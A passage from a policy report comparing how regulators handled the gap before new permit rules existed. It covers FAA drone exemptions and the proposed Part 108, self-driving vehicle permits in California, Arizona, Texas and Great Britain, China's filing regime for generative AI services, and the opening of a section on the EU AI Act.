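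The best-documented violator is SkyPan International, an aerial photography company whose clients included Wells Fargo. The FAA accused it of unauthorized flights over New York and Chicago between 2012 and 2014 and proposed a fine of about $2 million in 2015. SkyPan settled for $200,000 in January 2017 (Vanian, 2017, *Aerial Photography Company Settles With FAA Over Illegally Flying Drones*), nearly five months after the general rule took effect. This case and Pirker's show that some companies sold drone photography during the ban, and that penalties came late and were reduced in settlement. Nobody knows how many other companies did the same. The number of fines would reflect the FAA's enforcement effort more than the number of violations, and the thousands of later petitions could have come from firms that had waited or from firms that had been flying all along.

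Evidence that the ban drove testing abroad comes mostly from the companies themselves. Google tested delivery drones in Australia in 2014. In March 2015 an Amazon executive told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken so long to approve a test drone that the company had moved on to newer designs, which it was already testing abroad. Amazon was lobbying for looser rules, so it had a reason to blame the FAA. Its account is credible, but large firms test in several countries for many reasons. Both companies also wanted to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, which Part 107 did not generally allow either. Their choices are weak evidence of how the ban affected the photographers and surveyors who made up most of the exemption holders.

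The safety record does not show whether the ban was worthwhile. *FAA Settles Case Testing Legality of Commercial Drone Ban* (2015), by the privacy group EPIC, mentions a drone that crashed on the White House grounds that January, but its operator was flying for fun. The operator of a drone that hit an Army helicopter near New York in September 2017, the first such collision the NTSB confirmed in the United States, was also flying for fun. The FAA reported in August 2015 that pilots had sighted more than 650 drones so far that year, compared with 238 in all of 2014. Pilots usually cannot tell who is flying a drone or why, and some probably mistook birds or balloons for drones.

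Hobbyists, whom the ban did not cover, caused the two accidents. This weakens the case for treating paid and unpaid flights differently. It does not show that commercial flights were safe, because the ban kept their number down. Nobody counted those flights, so their accident rate cannot be calculated.

### Flying beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 left the ban in place for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which long pipeline inspections and most parcel deliveries require. A company needs a waiver or an exemption for these flights, and must show how its drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). That took more than nine years, whereas the FAA granted its first 1,000 exemptions under section 333 in just over ten months.

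Risk explains part of the difference. Under section 333 the FAA could give nearly everyone the same conditions because a person was always watching the drone and the sky around it. When a drone flies beyond sight, equipment has to replace that person. Most waivers rely on a receiver for the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast. Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some low-flying helicopters do not have to broadcast, and a drone with only this receiver cannot detect those that don't. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can help, but they add weight or work only in some places.

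The FAA has also run capped pilot programs to learn more. One ran from 2017 through 2020, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. Its successor, BEYOND, ended in 2025, and the agency has since started a second phase covering flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*).

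In 2024 Congress again set deadlines for a general rule. It gave the FAA four months, until September 2024, to propose one and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The FAA published the proposal, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025, almost eleven months late. Because the second deadline ran from publication, the delay also moved the final rule's due date from January to December 2026.

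The most contested part of the proposal is the right of way. Today a small drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to the drone, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. Drone companies would benefit because they would no longer have to detect every glider. Pilots who now fly lawfully without broadcasting equipment would bear the burden, and they may not be able to see a small drone in time to avoid it. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this point. A month later GAO recommended that the FAA set technical milestones for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

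The final rule went to the White House for review on July 10, 2026, and was still there on December 3, four days before the deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* expect it to be only a starting point for flying at commercial scale. Until the rule takes effect, operators need individual FAA permission to fly beyond their pilots' sight.

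## Self-driving vehicles: California, Arizona, Texas and Great Britain

A self-driving car company could avoid one state's restrictions by moving to another, because federal law largely leaves states to decide who or what may drive on their roads. An American drone company had to leave the country to escape the FAA's ban. California passed a permit law in 2012, finished its rules for driverless cars in 2018 and admitted heavy trucks in 2026. Arizona and Texas let companies start without a permit. Great Britain, which has one national law, is issuing short pilot permits while it builds the full system.

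Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal government does not review a vehicle before it is sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it later finds a defect. No federal standard covers how well software must drive, so a company that installs its system in an ordinary car needs no federal approval. A vehicle that breaks an existing standard, such as one with no brake pedal, needs an exemption, which NHTSA can grant for up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. NHTSA has invited developers to send it safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary, and the law firm Covington notes that the agency neither approves nor comments on them. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would set federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthen NHTSA's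 powers, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an article in the trucking publication CCJ.

### When California's ban took effect

The California Legislature stated in *SB 1298* (2012) that California did not prohibit self-driving cars, that companies had already operated them safely on public roads, and that legislators wanted to avoid interrupting this work. The law allowed a company to test a car if a licensed driver sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the company had $5 million in insurance. Any other use, including testing with an empty driver's seat and selling cars or rides to the public, was unlawful until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an application. The DMV had to write rules for testing and for applications by January 1, 2015.

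To protect companies in the meantime, the legislature preserved the existing freedom to operate until 120 days after the DMV adopted the required regulations. The DMV filed its rules for testing with a driver on May 19, 2014, and they took effect 120 days later, on September 16 (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00*). From that day, nobody could operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as the law and the new rules allowed. But the DMV had not yet written the rules for applications, so driverless testing and public use became illegal with no way to get permission.

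The legislature probably did not intend this. The 120-day clause refers to the regulations required by a paragraph that covers both testing and applications, so the DMV could arguably have waited until it had finished both. By issuing the testing rules first, it ended the permissive default for every use when it was ready to permit only testing.

The second set of rules took much longer. The California DMV lists a first draft in December 2015, a revised draft in September 2016, a formal proposal in March 2017 and two more revisions that autumn. The state approved the rules on February 26, 2018, almost 38 months after the deadline, and the DMV began approving applications on April 2. The gap period for driverless cars had lasted three and a half years.

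Google, whose car project became Waymo in 2016, did not wait for California's rules. In October 2015 it sent a blind man on a ride through Austin, Texas, alone in a car with no steering wheel, and in late 2017 Waymo began running cars with empty driver's seats in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Still, the late rules may have set California back less than the dates suggest. By January 2019 the DMV had approved 62 companies for testing with a driver but only Waymo for testing without one, and Waymo had still not used that permission in November 2019. Most developers were not ready to remove the driver, and Waymo, which was ready, could already do so in Arizona.

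### Uber's week in San Francisco

In mid-December 2016, Uber launched 16 self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, although 20 other companies had obtained one. *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (Galvan, 2016) reports Uber's argument that the law did not apply because the cars were not sophisticated enough to drive themselves continuously. Uber also based its argument on the safety drivers who were always in the cars (Fortune, 2016).

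Uber's argument had some basis in the 2012 law, which covers technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator" and excludes driver-assistance systems such as lane keeping. A prototype that a person must watch constantly arguably lacks this ability. But the law also requires a driver in every test car to monitor it, so on Uber's reading almost no test car would have needed a permit. Uber was also advertising the cars as self-driving.

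After a week of negotiations, the DMV announced that it would revoke the registrations of all 16 cars because the cars were not properly marked as test vehicles. It invited Uber to apply for a permit, and Uber declined. Brazil had failed for years to enforce its ban on modified soy against thousands of farmers, but California was dealing with one well-known company, whose cars needed DMV registration to drive legally on public roads.

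Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had been trying to attract Uber on social media that week. "California may not want you, but we do," he said. The next day Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016).

California's law may not have caused Uber's move to Arizona. Fortune noted that Uber already had operations there and might have planned to test there anyway, and Uber's spokesman would not say whether it had. The permit was not hard to get. A company had to train its operators, test in controlled conditions first, report crashes and tell the DMV each year how often its drivers had to take over. But it could not charge passengers, which mattered to a ride-hailing firm. Uber eventually applied and received a California permit in March 2017, but it kept testing in Arizona, where it needed no permit.

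### The crash in Tempe

An executive order of August 2015 allowed companies to test automated vehicles in Arizona without applying to the state. They could test with or without a person inside, provided someone could direct the vehicle if necessary.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber Volvo with one operator in the driver's seat hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had been traveling at 45 miles an hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

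The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicyclist. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake at full force if that could only soften the crash. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

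Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations later suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the camera recordings of the operators.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after prosecutors had declined to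 charge Uber.

Seventeen days before the crash, Ducey had signed an order requiring companies to send the state a written statement before long-term testing of cars with nobody inside. The state had no procedure for checking these statements, and Uber did not have to send one because it always had an operator in the car. Ducey suspended Uber's testing on March 26. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. In November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

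### What one crash can show about a default

Arizona's permissive default did not require any outside review of Uber's safety arrangements before its cars went on the road. Uber had no corporate safety plan. An official reviewing a permit application could have asked for one, or asked why only one person was monitoring a car whose automatic emergency braking Uber had disabled. The NTSB's investigation provides good evidence that Arizona missed a chance to raise these issues.

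The Tempe crash is poor evidence that California's permit would have saved the woman's life. Uber held that permit for most of the year before the crash, and the permit allowed a single operator. Pennsylvania's guidance would have done more to protect her, because it calls for a second operator or enhanced training for tests on roads faster than 25 miles an hour. But Pennsylvania published the guidance in July 2018, after the crash, and its officials told the NTSB that the crash had strongly influenced it.

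One death also cannot show how dangerous a state's policy is. American drivers kill someone about once every 90 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven only a few million, so Uber's record looked bad even allowing for chance. But Waymo was testing in the same metropolitan area under the same order and killed nobody. The difference between the two companies is at least as likely to explain the crash as the difference between Arizona and California.

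California has also had a serious crash, although it requires permits. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise had every permit it needed. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. The permit system let the regulator stop one company without stopping the rest, though Arizona's governor had done the same in eight days without a permit law.

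Comparing states would provide better evidence than any single crash, but the NTSB found that no comprehensive study had tested state rules against measures of safety. It doubted that California's or Pennsylvania's approach was necessarily the best. Critics of California's annual count of driver takeovers, for example, argue that it encourages companies to make their systems hand over control less often, even when handing over is safer.

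Pennsylvania also showed that companies sometimes seek approval they do not need. Its testing permit was voluntary, yet all six developers testing in the state applied, because the permit served as a stamp of approval. The state approved none of them until they had answered further questions. Uber, one of the six, resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators per car and a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Two years later it sold its self-driving business to Aurora, a self-driving truck developer that now operates in Texas.

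### Trucks: free to start in Texas, shut out of California

Before 2017 no Texas law mentioned self-driving vehicles. According to Roads & Bridges' *New law allows driverless vehicles on Texas roads* (2017), the lack of a law made some manufacturers wary of testing there, although nothing prohibited it. An unwritten permissive default is less useful to a cautious company because a police officer or a city may not interpret the law as the company does.

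A Texas law that took effect in September 2017 allowed vehicles to drive themselves, with or without a person inside, if they could obey traffic laws, carried a recording device, met federal standards, were registered and had ordinary insurance. Companies did not have to apply to anyone, so the state had no permit to withdraw. The law also barred state agencies and cities from adding their own rules.

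Until April 28, 2026, California excluded self-driving vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more, including their maximum load, even from testing with a driver. The exclusion covered every large freight truck and ended more than eleven years after the state's ban took effect. CarrierAtlas, a trucking website, reports that many California companies therefore had to test their heaviest trucks in states such as Texas. They kept their engineers in California and moved their trucks to comply with the law, whereas Uber had moved in protest after a dispute.

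By February 2026 the truck developers Aurora, Bot Auto, Kodiak, Torc and Waabi had given Texas plans for how emergency crews should deal with their vehicles, according to the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Aurora had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in May 2025, but within weeks it moved an observer into the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. When Texas published its first list of registered vehicles in May 2026, Aurora had 91, more than any other truck operator, according to The Alert Desk's *Waymo Leads Texas in Autonomous Vehicle Registrations*. Registration does not mean that all 91 were running without a driver, but California had no trucks that could lawfully do so.

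Part of the difference would exist under identical laws, because Texas has little snow and long, straight freight routes between large cities, which would have attracted developers anyway. But California's weight limit is clearly why none of them tested heavy trucks there as well. It is also unclear which state was safer. California avoided any risk from experimental trucks but gained no experience with them, and Texas did not know how many it had until 2026.

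### What California now asks of trucks

The California DMV published draft rules in August 2024, went through three more rounds of public comment, and finished the rules in April 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a sequence of three permits. A company must test its trucks with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to carry freight commercially with no driver.

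Heavy trucks must cover 500,000 test miles in each of the two testing stages, ten times the requirement for cars. At least 200,000 of the total million miles must be driven in California, according to Covington. Ten trucks each running 2,000 miles a week would need 25 weeks per stage, or almost a year in all, plus the time the DMV takes to review each application. Companies that have operated in Texas for years have an advantage if their earlier miles count.

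Each application must include a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the company operating it are safe. The safety case must cover at least 14 subjects, and the DMV can hire outside experts to check it. The DMV will refuse a commercial permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury, a phrase the rules do not define. A company must have its permit modified if it makes any of seven kinds of change, including changing the days of the week it operates, and it may have to drive more test miles and revise its safety case. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, so it can reduce a full permit to a limited pilot without revoking it.

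A few restrictions remain. Driverless trucks must stop at highway patrol weigh stations like any other truck, and heavy passenger vehicles are generally barred, except that public bodies and universities may run transit vehicles up to 14,001 pounds. The new rules may not last in this form, because the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, have promised to sue, and Covington reports that state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

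### Texas brings in a permit

Texas moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when its legislature passed *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires state authorization to carry goods or passengers commercially with no human driver. The law took effect on September 1, 2025, but two agencies had until December 1 to write rules, and nobody had to comply until 90 days after those rules took effect.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles published its proposed rules in July 2025, before the law was in force. The rules took effect on February 27, 2026, which made May 28 the first day of enforcement. Companies could apply online by April 21, according to the department's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). The department was therefore accepting applications at least five weeks before anyone needed its permission, which few of the agencies in earlier cases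 managed.

Texas did not exempt companies already on the road from its authorization requirement. Waymo, which had carried paying passengers in Austin since March 2025, needed the same authorization as a newcomer, but both could operate without it until May 28. The city of Austin asked for transitional provisions to protect its existing cooperation with operators. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles refused in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), citing the grace period. The law also does not let companies keep operating while their applications are pending, so a company still waiting on May 28 would have had to stop or commit a misdemeanor for every day it continued.

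This was a small risk because Texas requires little of companies. They certify their own compliance, and the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles must approve any complete application. Authorizations are free and do not expire, according to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

| | California, heavy trucks | Texas, any vehicle used commercially without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Road testing first | 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then 500,000 without | None |
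| Evidence | A safety case on at least 14 subjects | A signed statement that each vehicle meets six conditions, and a plan for emergency crews |
| Decision | The DMV judges whether the risk is unreasonable | The department must approve a complete application |
| Later changes | Seven kinds need a modified permit | The company reports material changes within 30 days |
| Grounds for stopping a company on safety | Unreasonable risk or imminent hazard | A vehicle has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, and the company has failed to fix the problem in time |

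In Texas, a company can also challenge a suspension at a state hearing office, and it automatically gets its authorization back if the hearing does not take place within the legal time limit. An understaffed agency therefore cannot keep a suspended company off the road by being slow, as the EU kept modified crops off the market. The same clause could return an unsafe operator to the road because the hearing office had a backlog.

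Texas immediately gained information about its robotaxi operators. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported that the state's public register showed 577 Waymo vehicles and 42 from Tesla on May 28. This was the first official count of Tesla's robotaxis in Texas since the company launched the service almost a year earlier. Since May 28, anyone has been able to check whether an operator has authorization and file a complaint with the department.

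Texas and California used almost the same ban, which starts a fixed number of days after the rules are made. It worked better in Texas, where the task was easier because a self-certified form needs no test methods or expert reviewers. Texas also delayed the ban until both agencies had finished their rules, so no activity became illegal before its rules were written.

### Great Britain's pilot permits

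The British Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* knowing that most of it could not work for years. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. Before then, according to the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, a government guidance page, officials must write detailed regulations, design a vehicle approval process, arrange to supervise vehicles on the road and set up independent incident investigators. Until a part of the Act is in force, the older law applies. Companies may test automated cars with a safety driver under a code of practice, but taxi and bus laws written for vehicles with drivers are an obstacle to a paid service with nobody at the wheel.

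The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services deals with that obstacle and needs less preparation, so the government brought it forward. It consulted the public from July to September 2025, and the transport minister Simon Lightwood presented the regulations to Parliament on April 23, 2026 (Lightwood 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). That part of the Act came into force on May 15 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*). Waymo had already announced plans to carry passengers in London, and so had Uber, this time with the British developer Wayve.

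A permit can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. This makes them time-limited pilots, since an operator must return to the government with a record of real journeys before it can continue. Under the government's guidance for councils, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), every licensing authority in a service's area must agree to it if it resembles a taxi or minicab. A city can therefore keep such a pilot off its streets, which Texas forbids its cities to do, but an operator crossing several council areas needs several agreements.

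An operator that wants to renew must apply between six and two months before its permit expires, which on a 12-month permit means between six and ten months after it starts. If the government has not decided by the time the permit expires, a timely application appears to keep the service lawful until the government decides. This application shield covers only operators that have already passed one review, whereas American hazardous waste sites got the same kind of protection by filing a short form.

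The rule on late renewals could matter soon. A 12-month permit granted in the summer of 2026 would expire in the summer of 2027, before the rest of the Act is due, and an 18-month permit would expire around the end of 2027. If the full system is delayed as long as California's was, the first operators will still be carrying passengers under renewed or extended pilot permits well after 2027.

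## Generative AI services in China: no public launch before filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, applied a prohibitive default to generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video. Companies could develop such software and sell it to other businesses, but they could not open it to the general public until the CAC had accepted a filing. The first public chatbots cleared review 15 days after the rules for them took effect, whereas Great Britain gave itself about three years to build a permit system for self-driving vehicles.

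### From the April draft to the August launches

Baidu, China's leading search company, began invitation-only tests of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on March 16, 2023. The CAC published draft rules on April 11, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Under the draft, a company would have to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a generative AI product to the public. The product's output would have to be "true and accurate", and if it included banned content, the company would have three months to prevent a recurrence, for example by retraining the model.

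The CAC and six other government bodies issued the final rules in July, and they took effect on August 15. The rules, translated in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), were softer than the draft. They required companies to take "effective measures" to make content more accurate and dropped the three-month deadline. They also exempted anyone who developed or used generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

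Baidu's waiting list grew to more than 30,000 corporate clients and then to about 1.2 million, according to The National (2023). While companies waited, they could run small public tests, and products for businesses needed no prior approval, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah. Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023), warned in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a test with enough users could count as a public service, as could a business product that answered the public, such as a customer-service bot. On July 31, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the required licenses.

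The first approvals came late on August 30. KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023) lists eight organizations, including Baidu, the Chinese arm of TikTok owner ByteDance, three startups and two research institutes. Other Chinese media reported 11 approvals. Baidu opened Ernie Bot at around 11 p.m., and the next day it was the most popular free app in Apple's Chinese store.

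### What the rules said about launching first

The interim measures do not clearly forbid a company from launching before it files. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The draft required both steps before launch, but the final text dropped the word "before" and referred to older rules. Under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company had ten working days after launch to file. Under rules from 2018, it carried out the security assessment itself when a service went online.

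Both duties also predated the April draft. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, dates them to November 2018 and January 2023, and describes the draft as clarifying that they covered generative AI. Someone reading the rules literally might have concluded that Baidu could launch in March, assess itself and file within two weeks.

The CAC applied the rules differently. It created a separate and much harder filing for generative AI alongside the old one, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

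Scholars disagree about whether to call the filing requirement registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported that many companies merely had to register with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thought the procedure worked like licensing because officials did not accept a filing until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise found that officials tested public-facing models before launch and could keep them offline, which supports Sheehan's view. As in Europe's freeze on genetically modified crops, companies had to wait for officials to decide, regardless of what the written rules allowed.

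### How a company files

A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. By law it takes 30 working days, but in 2023 it usually took two to three months because officials asked for corrections. The generative AI filing comes next. Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for applicants in that southern city, sets out six steps:

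1. The company notifies the cyberspace office of its province and gets a form.
2. It gathers the documents, which include a security assessment report, a user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model and creates test accounts for officials, some with its extra content filters and some without.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
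5. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and tries again. If it passes, the file goes to the CAC.
6. The CAC repeats the review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

Testing an account without filters lets officials see what the model itself produces, which matters if a filter later breaks or a user gets around it.

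The CAC does not publish the questions its testers ask, but companies now prepare their applications using a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard lists 31 types of risk, and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all of them, according to the translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse every sensitive question. The standard is based on a technical document of February 2024, first released as a draft in October 2023, according to CSET. The first eight organizations had passed at least a month before even that draft was public.

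Estimates of the number of test questions vary widely. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, gives a minimum of 2,000, plus at least 500 that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 20,000 to 70,000. The larger figure probably reflects companies testing well beyond the minimum.

An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed can use a shorter procedure called registration. The provincial office handles it, and the company does not need to write a security assessment report. This spares the CAC from reviewing the same model repeatedly, much as the FAA's summary grants did for drones.

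There is no official national average waiting time. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts a typical wait at two to five months, and Tech Jacks Solutions puts it at three to six. A company that fails at the end and must start over may wait about a year. Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average to two months by giving applicants individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

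### 1,245 services, and an unknown number without a filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals. The figures for 2023 and August 2024 come from Cui (2025) in China Daily, and those for the end of 2024 from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. The 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 figures come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest from the CAC's November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

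| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 31, 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| March 31, 2025 | 346 | – |
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Beijing accounted for 325 services by late October 2026, about a quarter of the total, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The rules are still called "interim" more than three years after they took effect.

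A filing does not show that officials tested the version now in use. ChinaTalk found that the register generally tracks families of models and omits updates. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing, although AI companies release new versions frequently. Officials seem to stay in contact with companies after launch, as they do with other online platforms, but outsiders cannot see what they check.

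The CAC does not publish refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though some companies may spend a long time doing so. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that the country had 305 models, about 45 percent of which had completed a filing. Even if none of the 60 models from academic institutions had completed one, more than 100 other models had not either. Some of their developers may have been waiting for a decision, and others may have served only businesses or never applied.

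There is also no published count of public services operating without a filing. Providers must display their model's name and number, so a user or an app store can spot a service that has none. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service and can block services that foreign companies offer from abroad.

### Why the first companies waited only weeks

Most of the review probably took place before the rules took effect on August 15, so the 15 days from then to the first approvals understate how long the process took. Baidu waited 24 weeks from its first invitation-only test to its public launch, and the CAC put Ernie Bot's algorithm on a published list on June 20.

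Still, having an existing regulator saved a great deal of time. The CAC already had an online filing system, provincial offices and years of experience with the same internet companies, whereas the EPA in 1980 and the FDA in 2009 had to hire or train people for a new subject. The CAC also did not wait for a written standard. An American agency that did the same would risk losing in court, as the FDA did in August 2026 over a test it had never put out for public comment.

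But the CAC had the same offices and powers in March, when Baidu was already testing its chatbot, and it approved nobody until late August. Political priority better explains the timing. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) describes a government that had made AI one of a dozen technology priorities and, after a two-year crackdown on private companies, wanted them to help a weak economy. Competition with the United States added to the pressure. The FAA also had existing powers, and a deadline from Congress, yet it took more than two years to grant its first drone exemptions.

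The small number of applicants also helped. Few companies could train a competitive chatbot in 2023, while the FDA received 3,115 tobacco reports in three weeks. Because the ban came before a mass market had formed, the CAC had no backlog of products already on sale and no large group of users to cut off. Filings then multiplied, and in 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. Monthly filings have grown since then, which suggests that the CAC and its provincial offices have increased their capacity.

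Foreign companies have waited much longer. In November 2025, more than two years after Baidu, a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant became the first model from a foreign-owned company to pass the state filing in Beijing (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025, *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*). It used technology from ByteDance's Chinese arm. Apple's AI features for phones won approval in July 2026, and Apple was to work with Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In October the features had still not reached users in mainland China, nearly two years after their launch elsewhere (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple also had to find Chinese partners, so the filing rules probably account for only part of the delay.

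### Who can afford to file, and what the tests look for

Critics argue that the procedure favors large companies. A student startup has to meet the same requirements as Alibaba, including a security report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. Online vendors quoted a ChinaTalk reporter posing as a student founder between ¥15,000 and ¥80,000 (about $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing. Months of waiting probably hurt a small company more than the fee. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei units also helped draft the national standard that applicants now have to meet.

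Early approval was also valuable. An analyst at Morningstar thought the first companies approved could improve their products faster than competitors, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, expected a lot of feedback from users. However, the first group included Baichuan, a startup founded that year, while Alibaba was still waiting to launch. Companies that build on a filed model can now use the shorter registration, and some cities subsidize companies that complete a filing. The procedure seems to favor companies with money and experience over small newcomers, though 1,245 filings is far more than a few large companies could account for.

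The other main criticism concerns what the tests measure. CSET notes that some risks on the official list are widely recognized abroad, such as biased output, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concern China's political system and history. Companies have to make sure a chatbot will not describe Taiwan as independent or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Insiders told Bit Wise that content control was the testers' main concern.

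ChinaTalk found that the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely deal with a model's ability to help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or with the risk that it will act against its developer's intentions. Leading Chinese companies have done poorly on tests of such dangers, and regulators have not reacted much. Filing lets officials examine a model before the public can use it, but so far they have used the process mainly to control what models say.

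## The EU AI Act: duties postponed until standards exist

The EU's AI Act became law on August 1, 2024, with a starting date for each group of duties. In July 2026, six days before the largest group was due to start, the EU postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. China's internet regulator, by contrast, began reviewing chatbots before it had a written standard to judge them by.

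The Act sorts AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet to build face databases. It places documentation and safety duties on developers of *general-purpose models*, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Its longest list of requirements applies to *high-risk systems*. Some are stand-alone systems used for listed sensitive purposes, including hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. Others are built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and elevators.

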